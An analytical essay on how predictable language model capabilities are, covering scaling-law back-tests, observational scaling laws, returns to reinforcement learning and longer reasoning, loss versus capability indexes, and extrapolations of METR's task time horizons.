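Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023) reports back-tests, which involve hiding some known results and predicting them from the rest. The data covered 36 model sizes from 11 architectures, across five orders of magnitude of compute. Epoch AI estimated each model's loss from its size and training data, fitted an S-shaped curve from loss to benchmark score using the weaker models, and extended the curve to the stronger ones.

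Forecasts of the average score on a large collection of tasks were off by about 6 percentage points across a tenfold increase in compute. Single tasks were harder to forecast. More than half came within 10% error, but a minority had far larger errors. Multiple-choice tasks were among the worst, as one would expect, because their scores also depend on how much probability the model assigns to the wrong answers. The method also needed scores that had already begun to rise, so it could not forecast far ahead from weak models that all scored near the bottom.

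Average scores are more predictable than scores on single tasks, partly because overestimates on some tasks offset underestimates on others. Tasks also improve sharply at different levels of compute, so the average rises steadily. But Schaeffer and colleagues warn that shifts of probability among wrong answers don't cancel out when one averages over questions. A forecaster therefore can't safely derive the average score from average probabilities, but can fit a curve to the score directly.

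A smoothly rising average also hides how much each task improved, which may be what a planner most wants to know. A ten-point rise could mean that a model got slightly better at everything, or that it went from 0% to 100% on a tenth of the tasks. The difference is important if one of those tasks is finding flaws in widely used software.

Lourie and colleagues report the least encouraging figures for single tasks. They re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study by Gadre and colleagues and found that the score followed a straight line against a suitably transformed loss on 18 of them (39%). On the other 28, performance got worse with scale, rose and then fell, showed no trend, was too noisy to be useful, or stayed flat and then rose sharply.

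This result is compatible with Epoch AI's finding that performance on more than half of tasks could be predicted within 10%, because the two studies used different criteria. Performance on a task where nothing improves is easy to predict within 10%, but Lourie and colleagues would still count the task as trendless. Their criterion is closer to what a forecaster of new abilities needs, since a forecast of no change is not much help.

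Small changes in a test can also change the trend. Two research groups trained models on some of the same text and tested them on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions. One group's results followed a clean line, while the other's followed a curve that changed direction. The second group gave the models fewer answer choices and differed in some other details. On another task, a trend seemed to be missing only because the models' losses were too close together to show it.

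How loss relates to ability also depends on the text used to measure loss. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two web corpora, C4 and RedPajama, using a test of questions about conversations. The RedPajama models did better at a given loss on web text, but the C4 models did better at a given loss on computer code. OpenAI measured its published series on code, so another company that trains on a different mixture of data could record the same fall in loss on that code and gain different abilities.

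Lourie and colleagues draw on only two projects, and the second trained no model larger than a billion parameters, which is small by current standards. They also acknowledge that better methods may make the laws more reliable, just as training neural networks was once unreliable and became routine. Their figure of 39% is best read as a reason to check whether a law exists for a particular task before relying on one.

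### Predicting one ability from others

A forecaster can do better by predicting abilities from other abilities. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) collected the scores of 77 published models from 21 families on eight standard benchmarks. Three underlying dimensions accounted for about 97% of the variation between models. The first, roughly general ability, accounted for nearly 80% alone. The second gave more weight to reasoning and the third to programming.

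Their law has two parts:

score = σ(w·S + b), where S = θ log C + v.

S is a model's position on the three dimensions, C is its training compute, and σ is an S-shaped function that keeps the score between 0 and 1. The numbers w and b depend on the task and are the same for every model. The numbers θ and v depend on the model family and describe how efficiently its developer turns compute into ability. Because w and b are shared across families, a researcher can fit them to dozens of models at once instead of the three to five that a single family usually offers. With five models spread over several orders of magnitude of compute, a steep but smooth curve can look like a sudden jump, which is another reason some abilities had seemed emergent.

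Ruan and colleagues fitted the law to 47 weaker models and tested it on 30 stronger ones. To test the emergence claim directly, they chose four tasks that Wei and colleagues had labeled emergent: unscrambling words, answering questions in Persian, subtracting three-digit numbers and multiplying two-digit ones. For the arithmetic tasks, they lowered the cutoff between weak and strong models because too many of the weaker models could already do the arithmetic. On a scale from 0 to 100, the typical error in predicting multiplication scores was about 33 points using compute alone and 11 points using the new law. For unscrambling words, the error fell from 11 points to 5.

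They also predicted how well GPT-4 would perform as an agent, using only models no more capable than GPT-3.5. On one of the two agent benchmarks, the typical error for the held-out models was under two points. The forecast depended heavily on programming scores.

These results are impressive, but the forecasts relied on benchmark scores that aren't available for a model that doesn't exist yet. Ruan and colleagues predicted GPT-4's score as an agent from its own scores on the simpler benchmarks. To forecast a future model, one must first predict those scores from compute, using the second part of the law. That part fits well within a model family, where the main dimension rises almost linearly with the logarithm of compute, but it assumes that the family's efficiency stays the same.

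In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) used thousands of published models to test how well pretraining compute predicts benchmark scores. At each level of compute, they estimated the score that only the top 2% of models exceed, rather than the typical score, so that models with poor post-training wouldn't lower the curve. They fitted the curve to models from one period and checked it against models from the next. On four of six benchmarks, the share of new models below the curve was within two percentage points of the intended 98%. On hard mathematics problems, newer models kept scoring above the curve because developers were getting better results from the same pretraining compute.

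The relation between compute and attainable scores can therefore stay stable for some abilities while it shifts for others. It shifted most in mathematics, where recent gains have also been most striking. Zhang and colleagues deliberately compared new and old models only where their compute overlapped, so they showed that a curve can stay accurate over time, but not that it extends to models larger than any in the data.

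### What an average loss leaves out

If averaging the loss discards information, a forecaster might recover some by keeping the loss on each token. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network that takes the probabilities a model gave to 256,000 tokens of text and the model's benchmark scores over the first fifth of its training, and predicts the scores for the rest. Across 66 tasks, its average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for the usual S-shaped curve that maps loss to score.

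The comparison favored the curve, because Hu and colleagues gave it the true future loss, which would normally have to be predicted. The curve was still less accurate on nine of the ten main benchmarks than another version of their network, which was given no losses and only extended the early scores. So for a model already in training, a few early scores on a task can predict later scores better than the exact final loss does. The curve's error was also about four times as large on unfamiliar model families as on repeat runs of familiar ones, so a curve fitted to one laboratory's models may predict another's poorly.

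Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, instead had candidate models read worked solutions to hard problems, written by stronger models. They recorded measures such as how highly each candidate ranked the next token in the solution. A model that can't yet solve a problem may still rank the tokens in a crucial step highly, so these measures can show progress while the benchmark score remains near zero.

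Across 18 reasoning models and six benchmarks of difficult mathematics, science and programming, ordinary loss on web text only weakly matched the models' ranking, with a rank correlation of 0.36, where 1 would be perfect agreement. A combination of the new measures reached 0.81 on benchmarks not used to choose it. Loss did poorly partly because it does not measure the effects of later training. In a separate test on models still in training, forecasts across an 18-fold increase in compute had about half the error of existing methods.

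This looks like the most promising way to get early warning of a specific ability, but it requires giving the model an existing solution, so it can't be used on unsolved problems such as unproved theorems.

### The weak and the strong scaling hypothesis

People who say that "scaling works" may mean that loss keeps falling or that models keep gaining new abilities. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin call the first claim, that loss on unseen data falls as a power law as compute grows, the weak scaling hypothesis. Their strong scaling hypothesis is that new cognitive abilities emerge unexpectedly as the loss falls. They argue that the weak hypothesis is testable but uninteresting by itself. They consider the strong one interesting, but say it can't be tested because it doesn't specify which abilities will emerge or when.

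The strong hypothesis is easier to judge when split into the claims it depends on:

1. Loss keeps falling as compute grows.
2. A model reaches a lower loss by learning more about whatever produced the text.
3. What it learns shows up as new abilities.
4. Those abilities arrive unexpectedly.

The claim that loss keeps falling is the weak hypothesis itself, and its record is very good. A flattening curve would refute it.

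The claim about learning is harder to check. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, argued that predicting the next token well means understanding the reality that produced it, and Pachocki takes a similar view. A model probably couldn't assign 99% probability to the correct answers to multiplication problems it has never seen without doing something like multiplication. But a model can also lower its loss by learning spelling, formatting or the habits of a particular website. Average loss doesn't distinguish between these kinds of learning, so a given fall could reflect a lot of new understanding or fairly little.

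Models generally gain new abilities as loss falls, but this does not hold for many particular tasks. In support of the general pattern, Lourie and colleagues cite three research groups who found that models with the same loss tend to get the same scores, even if one is larger and the other trained on more data. However, performance on some tasks got worse with scale. Models can also gain abilities without a lower loss. Ivanov estimates that among models with downloadable weights, a general capability index rose 52% as fast at a fixed loss as it did at the frontier, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%.

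The strong hypothesis would be better without the claim that abilities arrive unexpectedly. That claim makes it untestable, and Ruan and colleagues showed that several supposedly unexpected abilities were fairly predictable. They also published their fitted formulas in advance so that others could check them against models released after May 2024. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin ask for a hypothesis that could be proved wrong, and a version that names a task and the level of general ability at which models should master it would qualify. Some evidence could count against even the vague version, since several generations of falling loss with no new abilities would persuade most people to give it up.

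They also worry that a correct forecast of a test score may still be a poor forecast of what the model can do outside the test, and this worry is harder to answer. Psychologists have some idea of how a person's exam result relates to their other abilities, because human abilities develop together in familiar ways, but there is no comparable theory for AI.

### Did anybody predict the abilities on OpenAI's chart?

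When OpenAI published its models' losses, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction, objected that nobody had predicted "which capabilities would fall where on this y-axis" (quoted by Mowshowitz). If he is right, nobody would know whether a limit on loss would stop developers before they reached a dangerous ability or well after.

Taken literally, the objection is true, but it is a little unfair because OpenAI computed the losses on its own private code, so outsiders couldn't use them to make predictions. Some researchers did predict abilities from other measures of scale. Before GPT-4 finished training, OpenAI used models with a thousand times less compute to forecast its success rate on part of a set of programming problems. The best reply to the objection is the work of Ruan and colleagues, who forecast abilities that other researchers had cited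 as unpredictable, using models that could barely perform them.

But these forecasts concern tasks that somebody had already written down and that weaker models could sometimes do. Yudkowsky is presumably more worried about abilities that meet neither condition, and the objection still holds for those. According to Larsen and colleagues, Pachocki himself lists the gap between loss and practical evaluations among the proposal's difficulties. As overfeed.news reports it, he forecasts further transformative capabilities at a lower loss but doesn't name any. A forecaster at the end of 2025 could have projected higher average scores in mathematics for a model with a loss of 0.76, but could not have told from those scores that the model would begin producing groundbreaking results.

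## Gains from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

Since late 2024, reinforcement learning has produced some of the largest gains in model capabilities, partly by teaching models to use longer reasoning. Pretraining loss doesn't measure these gains. Reinforcement learning runs on the same chips as pretraining, so its hardware supply is about as secure as pretraining's, but researchers know much less about how much more training will improve capabilities.

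### Learning from checked answers

Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks needs a pretrained model and a large stock of problems whose answers a program can verify, such as mathematics questions with known solutions. A common version repeats four steps:

1. The model writes several attempts at the same problem, say 16, with enough randomness that they differ.
2. A program checks each final answer and scores it 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
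3. The training software subtracts the average score from the score of each attempt.
4. It then adjusts the model's weights so that the tokens in above-average attempts become more likely and those in below-average attempts less likely.

If four of the 16 attempts succeed, the average score is 0.25, so each success counts for +0.75 and each failure for −0.25. If all 16 fail or all 16 succeed, every difference from the average is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. Developers therefore need problems that the model can solve some of the time, and have to find harder ones as it improves.

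The score depends only on the final answer, so if attempts that double-check a calculation or abandon a bad approach and start again succeed more often, training makes those habits more common. They use more tokens, so the model learns to reason at length. In Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), Toby Ord notes that the first version of R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, used about 12,000 tokens per problem on AIME, an American mathematics competition, while the version released in May 2025 used about 23,000.

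Reinforcement learning improves the answers a model gives at a fixed length and also lets it make good use of more tokens. A developer pays for training once, but longer answers cost more every time somebody uses the model.

Returns to reinforcement learning have been measured for much less time than returns to pretraining. Pretraining's scaling laws date from 2020, while OpenAI announced its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. The announcement plotted performance against reinforcement learning compute and against thinking time, but OpenAI left the numbers off both compute axes. Each company also trains on its own collection of problems, so there is no shared measure of progress, and a curve from one collection may not apply to another.

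### Equal loss, unequal ability

Kaplan used OpenAI's loss figures to show how much a model can gain after pretraining. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) gives the losses and scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI's public scores, in the last column, are an independent check.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index | Epoch AI's index |
|---|---|---|---|
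| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 128.8 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.7 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 147.1 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137.6 |

o3 beat GPT-4.5 by 12 points on Anthropic's index and by more than 9 on Epoch AI's, even though GPT-4.5 had by far the lowest loss of these models. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also improved without a drop in loss, scoring 130, 132.9 and 140.5 with the same loss of 0.279 on the company's test text.

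Loss was still informative. GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, presumably because OpenAI built both on the same pretrained model. GPT-4.5, which has a lower loss, scored 9 or 10 points higher than GPT-4o. Kaplan concludes that loss tends to set a lower bound on a model's capabilities but no upper bound, as Faisal reports in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (2026).

Long reasoning probably doesn't explain the whole gap between GPT-4o and o3. GPT-4.1, which answers without long reasoning, came out in the same month as o3 and had the same loss. Epoch AI scores it at 137.5, almost halfway from GPT-4o to o3. OpenAI had evidently found other ways to improve a model after pretraining, perhaps including training it on the outputs of reasoning models.

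The table lacks the most informative model, a version of GPT-4.5 trained with o3's reinforcement learning. OpenAI never released one, so nobody outside the company knows whether the gains from pretraining and reinforcement learning simply add up or strengthen each other. If Pachocki is right that later methods mostly harness what pretraining provides, the same reinforcement learning should achieve more with a better base model, and lowering pretraining loss would improve capabilities more than GPT-4.5's score suggests.

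### Progress at a fixed loss

Kaplan's examples come from two companies and mostly cover the period when reasoning models first appeared. Ivanov estimated a more general rate from 19 reasoning models with downloadable weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026, by fitting

index = a + b × loss + c × release date.

Here c is the number of points a year that the index rises when loss stays the same. Ivanov corrected the losses for differences between tokenizers. The formula explained 90% of the variance in scores, and the estimate of c was 6.9 points a year, with a 95% interval of 4.8 to 9.0. Over the same era, the best open-weight reasoning models improved by 13.3 points a year. About half of their progress (6.9/13.3, or 52%, with an interval of 35% to 75%) therefore did not depend on lower loss.

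All 19 were already reasoning models, so the estimate excludes most of the initial jump from introducing reasoning. It covers later gains from better training problems, more reinforcement learning, longer answers and anything else that loss does not measure. It is therefore useful evidence that gains continued after the initial jump.

The sample is small, though, and newer models tend to have lower losses, so the effect of time is hard to separate from the effect of loss. Ivanov left out DeepSeek V4 Pro, one of the largest open-weight models, because it did not fit on the available machine. Using only one laboratory's models could change the estimate considerably, although 52% stayed within the error bars.

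Ivanov is unsure whether the result transfers to closed models. Open-weight developers can train on the outputs of stronger closed models and acquire reasoning skills that another company paid to discover. A frontier company has no stronger model to copy, so its progress at a fixed loss might be slower, but it may also spend far more on reinforcement learning, which would speed up that progress. From GPT-4o to o3, OpenAI gained about 20 points in 11 months with almost no change in loss. That is roughly three times Ivanov's rate, but the period includes the introduction of reasoning. The rate could change again if developers agreed to limit loss, because they would put more of their effort into later training.

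DeepSeek's releases show the difference between the first step and later ones more directly, because the company built four models on the same pretrained model within about five months. On Epoch AI's index, the original V3 scored 133.1 and R1, the first reasoning version, scored 139.7. A revised V3 without long reasoning scored 137.1, and a revised R1 scored 142.0. Reasoning training added 6.6 points at first. The next round added 2.3, and the revised R1 used almost twice as many tokens as the original on competition problems. The error margins of the two R1 scores overlap, so the second gain may be smaller or larger than 2.3 points.

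### Ord's argument that the returns are poor

In October 2025, Ord argued that reinforcement learning scales badly and that most of its benefit comes from longer, more expensive answers. He started with two curves OpenAI published for o1's performance on AIME problems. A hundredfold increase in inference compute raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while a hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. The reinforcement learning curve is about half as steep, so going from 20% to 80% by training alone would take about 10,000 times the compute. A later chart for o3 was consistent with this, showing a rise from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in training compute.

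By this calculation, ten times more reinforcement learning improves performance about as much as three times more inference. Ord then used two outside estimates that a hundredfold increase in training compute, roughly the step from one GPT generation to the next, improves performance as much as a thousandfold increase in inference. A developer would therefore need a millionfold increase in reinforcement learning to match one such step.

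Developers could afford the early increases because they initially spent very little on reinforcement learning. If it adds 1% to the cost of training, a tenfold increase raises the total by only about 9%. Once it costs as much as pretraining, another tenfold increase makes the total 5.5 times as large. A chart xAI showed in July 2025 suggested that Grok 4 had already reached equal spending on the two. Ord expected other companies to follow soon and thought one more tenfold increase would be the end of cheap scaling.

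Much of the benefit requires extra computation each time the model is used. For the first move from an ordinary model to a reasoning model, Ord attributed much more of the gain to chains of thought about 30 times as long than to better answers at a fixed length.

Ord's explanation for the poor returns is that reinforcement learning gives the model very little information. Late in pretraining, each token of text still provides about 3 bits. A right-or-wrong score provides at most 1 bit for a whole attempt, which may be 10,000 tokens long, or a million for a task that takes a person more than an hour. If the model succeeds with probability p, the score provides on average

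−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. That is 1 bit when the model succeeds half the time but only 0.08 bits when it succeeds 99% of the time, so raising a model's reliability from good to excellent could be especially slow.

The calculation gives an upper limit on what a model can learn, but Ord acknowledges that this limit may matter less than it seems, because developers can give partial credit and knowing whether an attempt succeeded is usually more useful than knowing the exact wording of a casual web comment. Ord also suspects that the low information content limits the breadth of what models learn more than the depth. DeepMind's early game-playing systems became superhuman at one game but could not transfer that skill to others, which suggests that gains on tasks that are easy to score may not carry over to work that is hard to score.

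The exchange rates are the weakest part of the argument. Ord took the slopes from charts that have no numbers on their compute axes and cover only one company's models on one kind of mathematics problem. One of the two outside estimates came from experiments with a board game. Epoch AI found that, in the early period, tripling the compute for post-training, the training that follows pretraining, was at least as useful as tripling pretraining compute. Ord's figures imply that tripling reinforcement learning compute is worth only about a 1.4-fold increase in pretraining compute. Both could be right if the first increases in post-training compute were unusually productive, which would support Ord's conclusion about later increases.

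### Fitted curves and the cost of answers

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, tested directly whether the returns are predictable. They spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on experiments and fitted the success rate R on held-out problems with an S-shaped curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B).

R₀ is the success rate before this training, A is the ceiling the model approaches, and C is the compute used. M is the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. Suppose a model starts at 20% with a ceiling of 60%, and B is 1. It reaches 40% when C equals M, about 56% with ten times as much compute, and just under 60% with a hundred times as much.

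Khatri and colleagues fitted a curve relating performance to compute over the first 50,000 GPU-hours of one reinforcement learning run, and accurately predicted the run's course up to 100,000. They also extended the curve for a larger model almost threefold. The relation has therefore been tested, but the published test covers only a factor of two or three in compute, while OpenAI's loss forecast for GPT-4 covered a factor of 10,000.

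The curve supports one of Ord's claims, that returns on a fixed set of problems eventually run out. To keep improving, a developer has to raise the ceiling with a better base model or training recipe, or move on to harder problems. Recipes differed in their ceilings, and some that performed better with little compute performed worse with a lot. A forecaster can therefore predict how a run will continue much more reliably than how the next recipe will perform.

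Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* reaches the opposite conclusion from Ord's about the cost of longer answers. A commenter on it suggested checking whether the inference cost of METR's tasks doubles faster than the length of the tasks that models can complete. Longer tasks should cost more, as they do when a person does the work. If task length and cost both double every four months, the cost of replacing an hour of human work stays the same, and companies can keep paying it. If cost doubles every two months instead, after a year the tasks are 8 times as long but cost 64 times as much. Replacing an hour of human work then costs 8 times what it did, and that can't continue for long.

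### What happened in 2026

Ord's argument was a reason to expect slower progress once reinforcement learning became expensive, but progress had not slowed by mid-2026. On Epoch AI's index, the best score rose from GPT-5's 150.0 in August 2025 to Claude Fable 5's 162.5 in June 2026, a rate of about 15 points a year.

This only partly answers Ord, because some of the improvement came from pretraining. OpenAI's loss fell quickly in 2026, although Ord had assumed that pretraining had stalled. Anthropic's figures are better evidence that later training was still producing gains. According to 机器之心, Fable 5.1 had almost the same loss as Fable 5 (0.248 against 0.250) but scored 4.7 points higher on Anthropic's index about two months later. An internal model from August had a lower loss than Opus 5.5 but scored 1.6 points lower on the index.

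Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, also disclosed that training most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations each, often far fewer. Some of these models advanced the frontier. That limit is about five times outsiders' usual estimate for GPT-4's training, so huge increases in the compute for a single training run can't explain the gains. Better methods, data and training problems probably account for much of them. Developers may therefore be able to avoid the expensive increases Ord described, but their progress becomes harder to forecast.

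### Why loss bent and the indexes did not

Longer reasoning may also explain why the capability indexes show no bend like the one in OpenAI's loss. Epoch AI's index and METR's both allow flexible use of output tokens, so they reflect better use of tokens as well as stronger base models, while loss reflects only the base models. METR suggests that models differ in how well they use longer outputs (research note by Kinniment, Shetty and Brian Goodrich, December 5, 2026, summarized by Techkoll).

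The balance between these two sources of progress has varied across OpenAI's models. In 2024 and 2025, its gains could have come mostly from better use of tokens, so the indexes rose while loss stayed nearly flat. When loss began to fall quickly in 2026, use of tokens may have improved more slowly, keeping overall progress on roughly the same path. This would explain why the indexes have no bend, but it requires one source to have weakened at about the time the other strengthened.

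METR offers the idea as a possible explanation, and its notes get less review than its reports. Researchers could test it by giving old and new models the same low token limit. If the hypothesis is right, scores under that limit should improve faster in 2026, along with loss. It would also mean that an index can rise smoothly even when the cause of the rise changes. A pause in pretraining did little harm to OpenAI's scores in 2024 because reasoning was improving quickly, but the same pause in 2027 could do much more.

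### A one-time boost or a lasting trend

Epoch AI found that the frontier of its index advanced by 6 points a year with non-reasoning models and by 14 points a year after reasoning models arrived in September 2024. The faster growth was still going in mid-2026, which doesn't fit a one-time boost where models jump to a higher level and then improve at the old rate. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI dated a 90% acceleration to April 2024, a few months before o1, so the timing only roughly matches the arrival of reasoning models.

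Each company may get this increase in speed only once. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024, the blogger observed in late 2026 that OpenAI's progress on the index had roughly doubled in speed in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Each company's trend looked about linear before and after its break. Many people attributed Anthropic's acceleration to AI agents that help with research, but nostalgebraist asked why it could not be the same benefit from large-scale reasoning training, arriving a year later.

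If that is right, forecasters should not expect another doubling just because they have seen two, though they can still expect the current rate to last for a while. The saving in pretraining is more clearly a one-time benefit, because a company that has already adopted reasoning methods can't save the same money again. Epoch AI estimates that these methods let OpenAI match GPT-4.5's performance with about $20 million of pretraining instead of $200 million.

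Giving existing models more time to reason on checkable tasks produces the gain that best meets the three conditions for being de-risked. The chips are on the way, and researchers have measured the effect on several models and benchmarks, though scores level off below 80% in some cases. If the computing power of the chips sold grows 2.5 times a year, it will grow about sixfold in two years. On a benchmark that follows the slope Ord found for inference, six times as much compute per question would raise a mid-range score by about 24 percentage points, for example from 40% to 64%. Growing numbers of users will take up some of that capacity, but companies can also use far more compute than average on a few valuable problems.

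Further reinforcement learning on checkable tasks meets the conditions less completely. Some improvement over the next two years counts as de-risked, because the hardware is coming and successive models have kept gaining without much change in loss, but the size of that improvement is uncertain. Ivanov's rate would add about 14 points in two years, roughly the gap between o1 and GPT-5.4, but it comes from open-weight models, and the published compute curves don't extend far enough to confirm it. A second jump as large as the one from GPT-4o to o3, with no improvement in pretraining, would probably need a new method, so it remains uncertain.

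## Extrapolating the length of tasks AI can complete

A time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, is easier to grasp than a point on a capability index. METR's chart of time horizons against release dates is among the most widely cited evidence of fast AI progress, and people often extend its line a year or more ahead. The chart is based mostly on software tasks with checkable results.

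### How METR measures a time horizon

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe the procedure behind Time Horizon 1.1, the version METR introduced in January 2026:

1. METR assembled 228 tasks, such as implementing a function or training a classifier. Each comes with written instructions and a program that scores the result.
2. Software engineers attempt each task against the clock, typically about four attempts per task. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times. For 29% of the tasks METR had no usable timing, often because too few people succeeded, and used an expert's figure instead.
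3. Each model attempts each task several times without help.
4. METR fits a curve that relates the model's success to task length, and reads off the length at which it crosses 50% or 80%.

The curve is

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t,

where p is the chance of success and t is the task's length in human time. A higher α means a more able model, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model when METR introduced the measure in March 2025, had a horizon of 59 minutes at 50% success and 15 minutes at 80%. Going from 15 minutes to an hour is two doublings, and over those two doublings its odds of success fell from 4 to 1 to even. Each doubling of length therefore halved the odds, and on a four-hour task the curve gives it odds of 1 to 4, or 20%.

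When calculating the horizon, METR ignores how long the model works. A model can also fail tasks shorter than its horizon. METR uses a 50% success rate as its main threshold because it is the easiest to estimate. Measuring a 99% horizon would require something like 300 varied tasks at each length, and if 2% of those tasks were broken, even a perfect model could not reach 99%.

### From one hour to 27

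*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) reports METR's first estimate that time horizons had doubled every 212 days (about seven months), plus or minus 40 days. Later models soon exceeded this trend. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a LessWrong thread, reports METR's results for mid-2025, and AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026) gives the result for Claude Opus 4.5.

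| Release | Model | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 4 minutes |
| February 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes |
| April 2025 | o3 | 1 hour 32 minutes |
| July 2025 | Grok 4 | 1 hour 50 minutes |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 hours 50 minutes |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours |

When METR (2026) moved to the new task suite in January, its estimate of the doubling time since GPT-2 stayed at 196 days. For models released since 2023, the doubling time was about 131 days.

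In their report of November 20, 2026, Kinniment and colleagues estimated that public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. That is still tenfold growth a year, so the slowdown that *METR Time Horizons* predicted had not yet begun. Growth from 59 minutes to 27 hours in 20 months implies an average doubling time of 4.2 months. The comparison is loose because the two figures come from different tasks, but doubling every seven months would have produced a horizon of only about seven hours.

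### Why the newest figures are the noisiest

METR needs tasks both shorter and longer than the length at which a model succeeds half the time to estimate that length. For the best models, it has almost no longer tasks left. In February, METR (2026) told its supporters that most of the tasks behind the original calculation had taken people eight hours or less. The new suite included longer tasks, but none over 30 hours.

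*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports an estimate that Opus 4.6 can complete tasks of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The upper end is more than twice the length of METR's longest task. At one doubling every 3.6 months, going from the lower end to the upper end would take 13 months. Cotra adds that METR has few long tasks, and that their human completion times are guessed more often than those of shorter tasks.

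Horizon estimates also depend on the shape of the fitted curve. A model sometimes fails a very easy task for reasons that have little to do with its length, and the logistic curve can fit such failures only by sloping more gently. The gentler slope lowers the 80% horizon and raises the 50% horizon. METR (2026) found that reasonable alternatives to its modelling choices lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%.

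The growth rate is more robust than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran the analysis treating the human times as uncertain. A systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would move every horizon up or down by a factor of 2.3, and counting people's failed attempts would raise horizons by 28–47%. Yet the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, because multiplying all the horizons by the same number leaves their growth rate unchanged. An error that grows with task length would distort the growth rate. For instance, if METR recruited stronger engineers for the harder tasks, those tasks would look shorter than they are, and recent progress would look slower. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

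### Extending the line by a year

A forecast from 27 hours depends heavily on which doubling time one uses:

| Months from November 2026 | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 86 hours | 49 hours |
| 12 | 270 hours | 90 hours |
| 24 | 2,700 hours | 290 hours |

A full-time worker puts in about 167 hours a month. After a year, the faster rate gives a horizon of more than a month and a half of work, and the slower rate gives just over two weeks.

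The January suite could not support any of these figures, since even the smallest is well beyond 30 hours. METR added longer tasks for the November update. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes a report in MIT Technology Review, describes them as "estimated to take humans far longer" than the old ones. Estimated lengths are less reliable than timed ones, but timing people soon becomes impractical as tasks get longer. Two attempts at each of 50 tasks of 270 hours would take 27,000 hours, or more than 13 years of one person's work. A claim about a 270-hour horizon would therefore depend not only on the extrapolation but largely on guesses about how long the tasks take.

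The same proportional increase in task length may also not always reflect the same gain in ability. Nguyen and Fithian used the results of 26 models to estimate how difficult each of METR's tasks is for AI, and compared that with the time it takes humans. Difficulty rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rose at all. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. They see no reason to assume that longer tasks will follow the same trend. Difficulty could level off again or rise more steeply. If it leveled off above 30 hours, horizons could grow rapidly with little change in ability.

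The forecast stays within the measured range if it predicts how often the models of late 2027 will complete a 27-hour task, rather than how long a task they will complete half the time. METR's curve, with the slope found for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, gives a success rate of about 91% if the horizon reaches 270 hours and about 77% if it reaches 90 hours. These rates are much closer together than the two horizons, and METR can check them with tasks it already has. The restated forecast also meets the requirement of a short reach much better.

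### What happens as a task gets longer

The trend alone doesn't show when it will change, so several researchers have looked for a mechanism behind it. Ord first proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of human task time, which makes the horizon a half-life. An agent with a 27-hour horizon would complete a 54-hour task 25% of the time, because it would have to get through two 27-hour stretches, each with a 50% chance of failure.

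This pattern would arise if long tasks were chains of subtasks and failing any one subtask meant failing the whole task. It would also explain why METR found nearly the same doubling time for 80% horizons (213 days) as for 50% horizons (212 days), since halving the failure rate doubles both horizons. People did not seem to follow the pattern. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, which implies a 6% success rate on 12-hour tasks, but their actual rate on those was above 20%. Ord suggested that people may be better at recovering from earlier mistakes.

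In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, largely withdrew the proposal. Gus Hamilton had fitted a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution, in which the chance of surviving to length t is

S(t) = e^(−(t/λ)^k).

The failure rate is constant if k is 1, and falls as the task goes on if k is below 1. Hamilton found that k was below 1 for every model, typically about 0.6, and was about 0.37 for people. Agents should therefore do better on very long tasks than a constant failure rate implies, but worse on short ones.

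The choice between these curves makes a large difference away from the 50% point. For an agent with a 27-hour horizon, they give:

| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | Success on a 270-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | 8.7 hours | 23 minutes | 0.1% |
| Falling failure rate (Weibull, k = 0.6) | 4.1 hours | 1.4 minutes | 6% |
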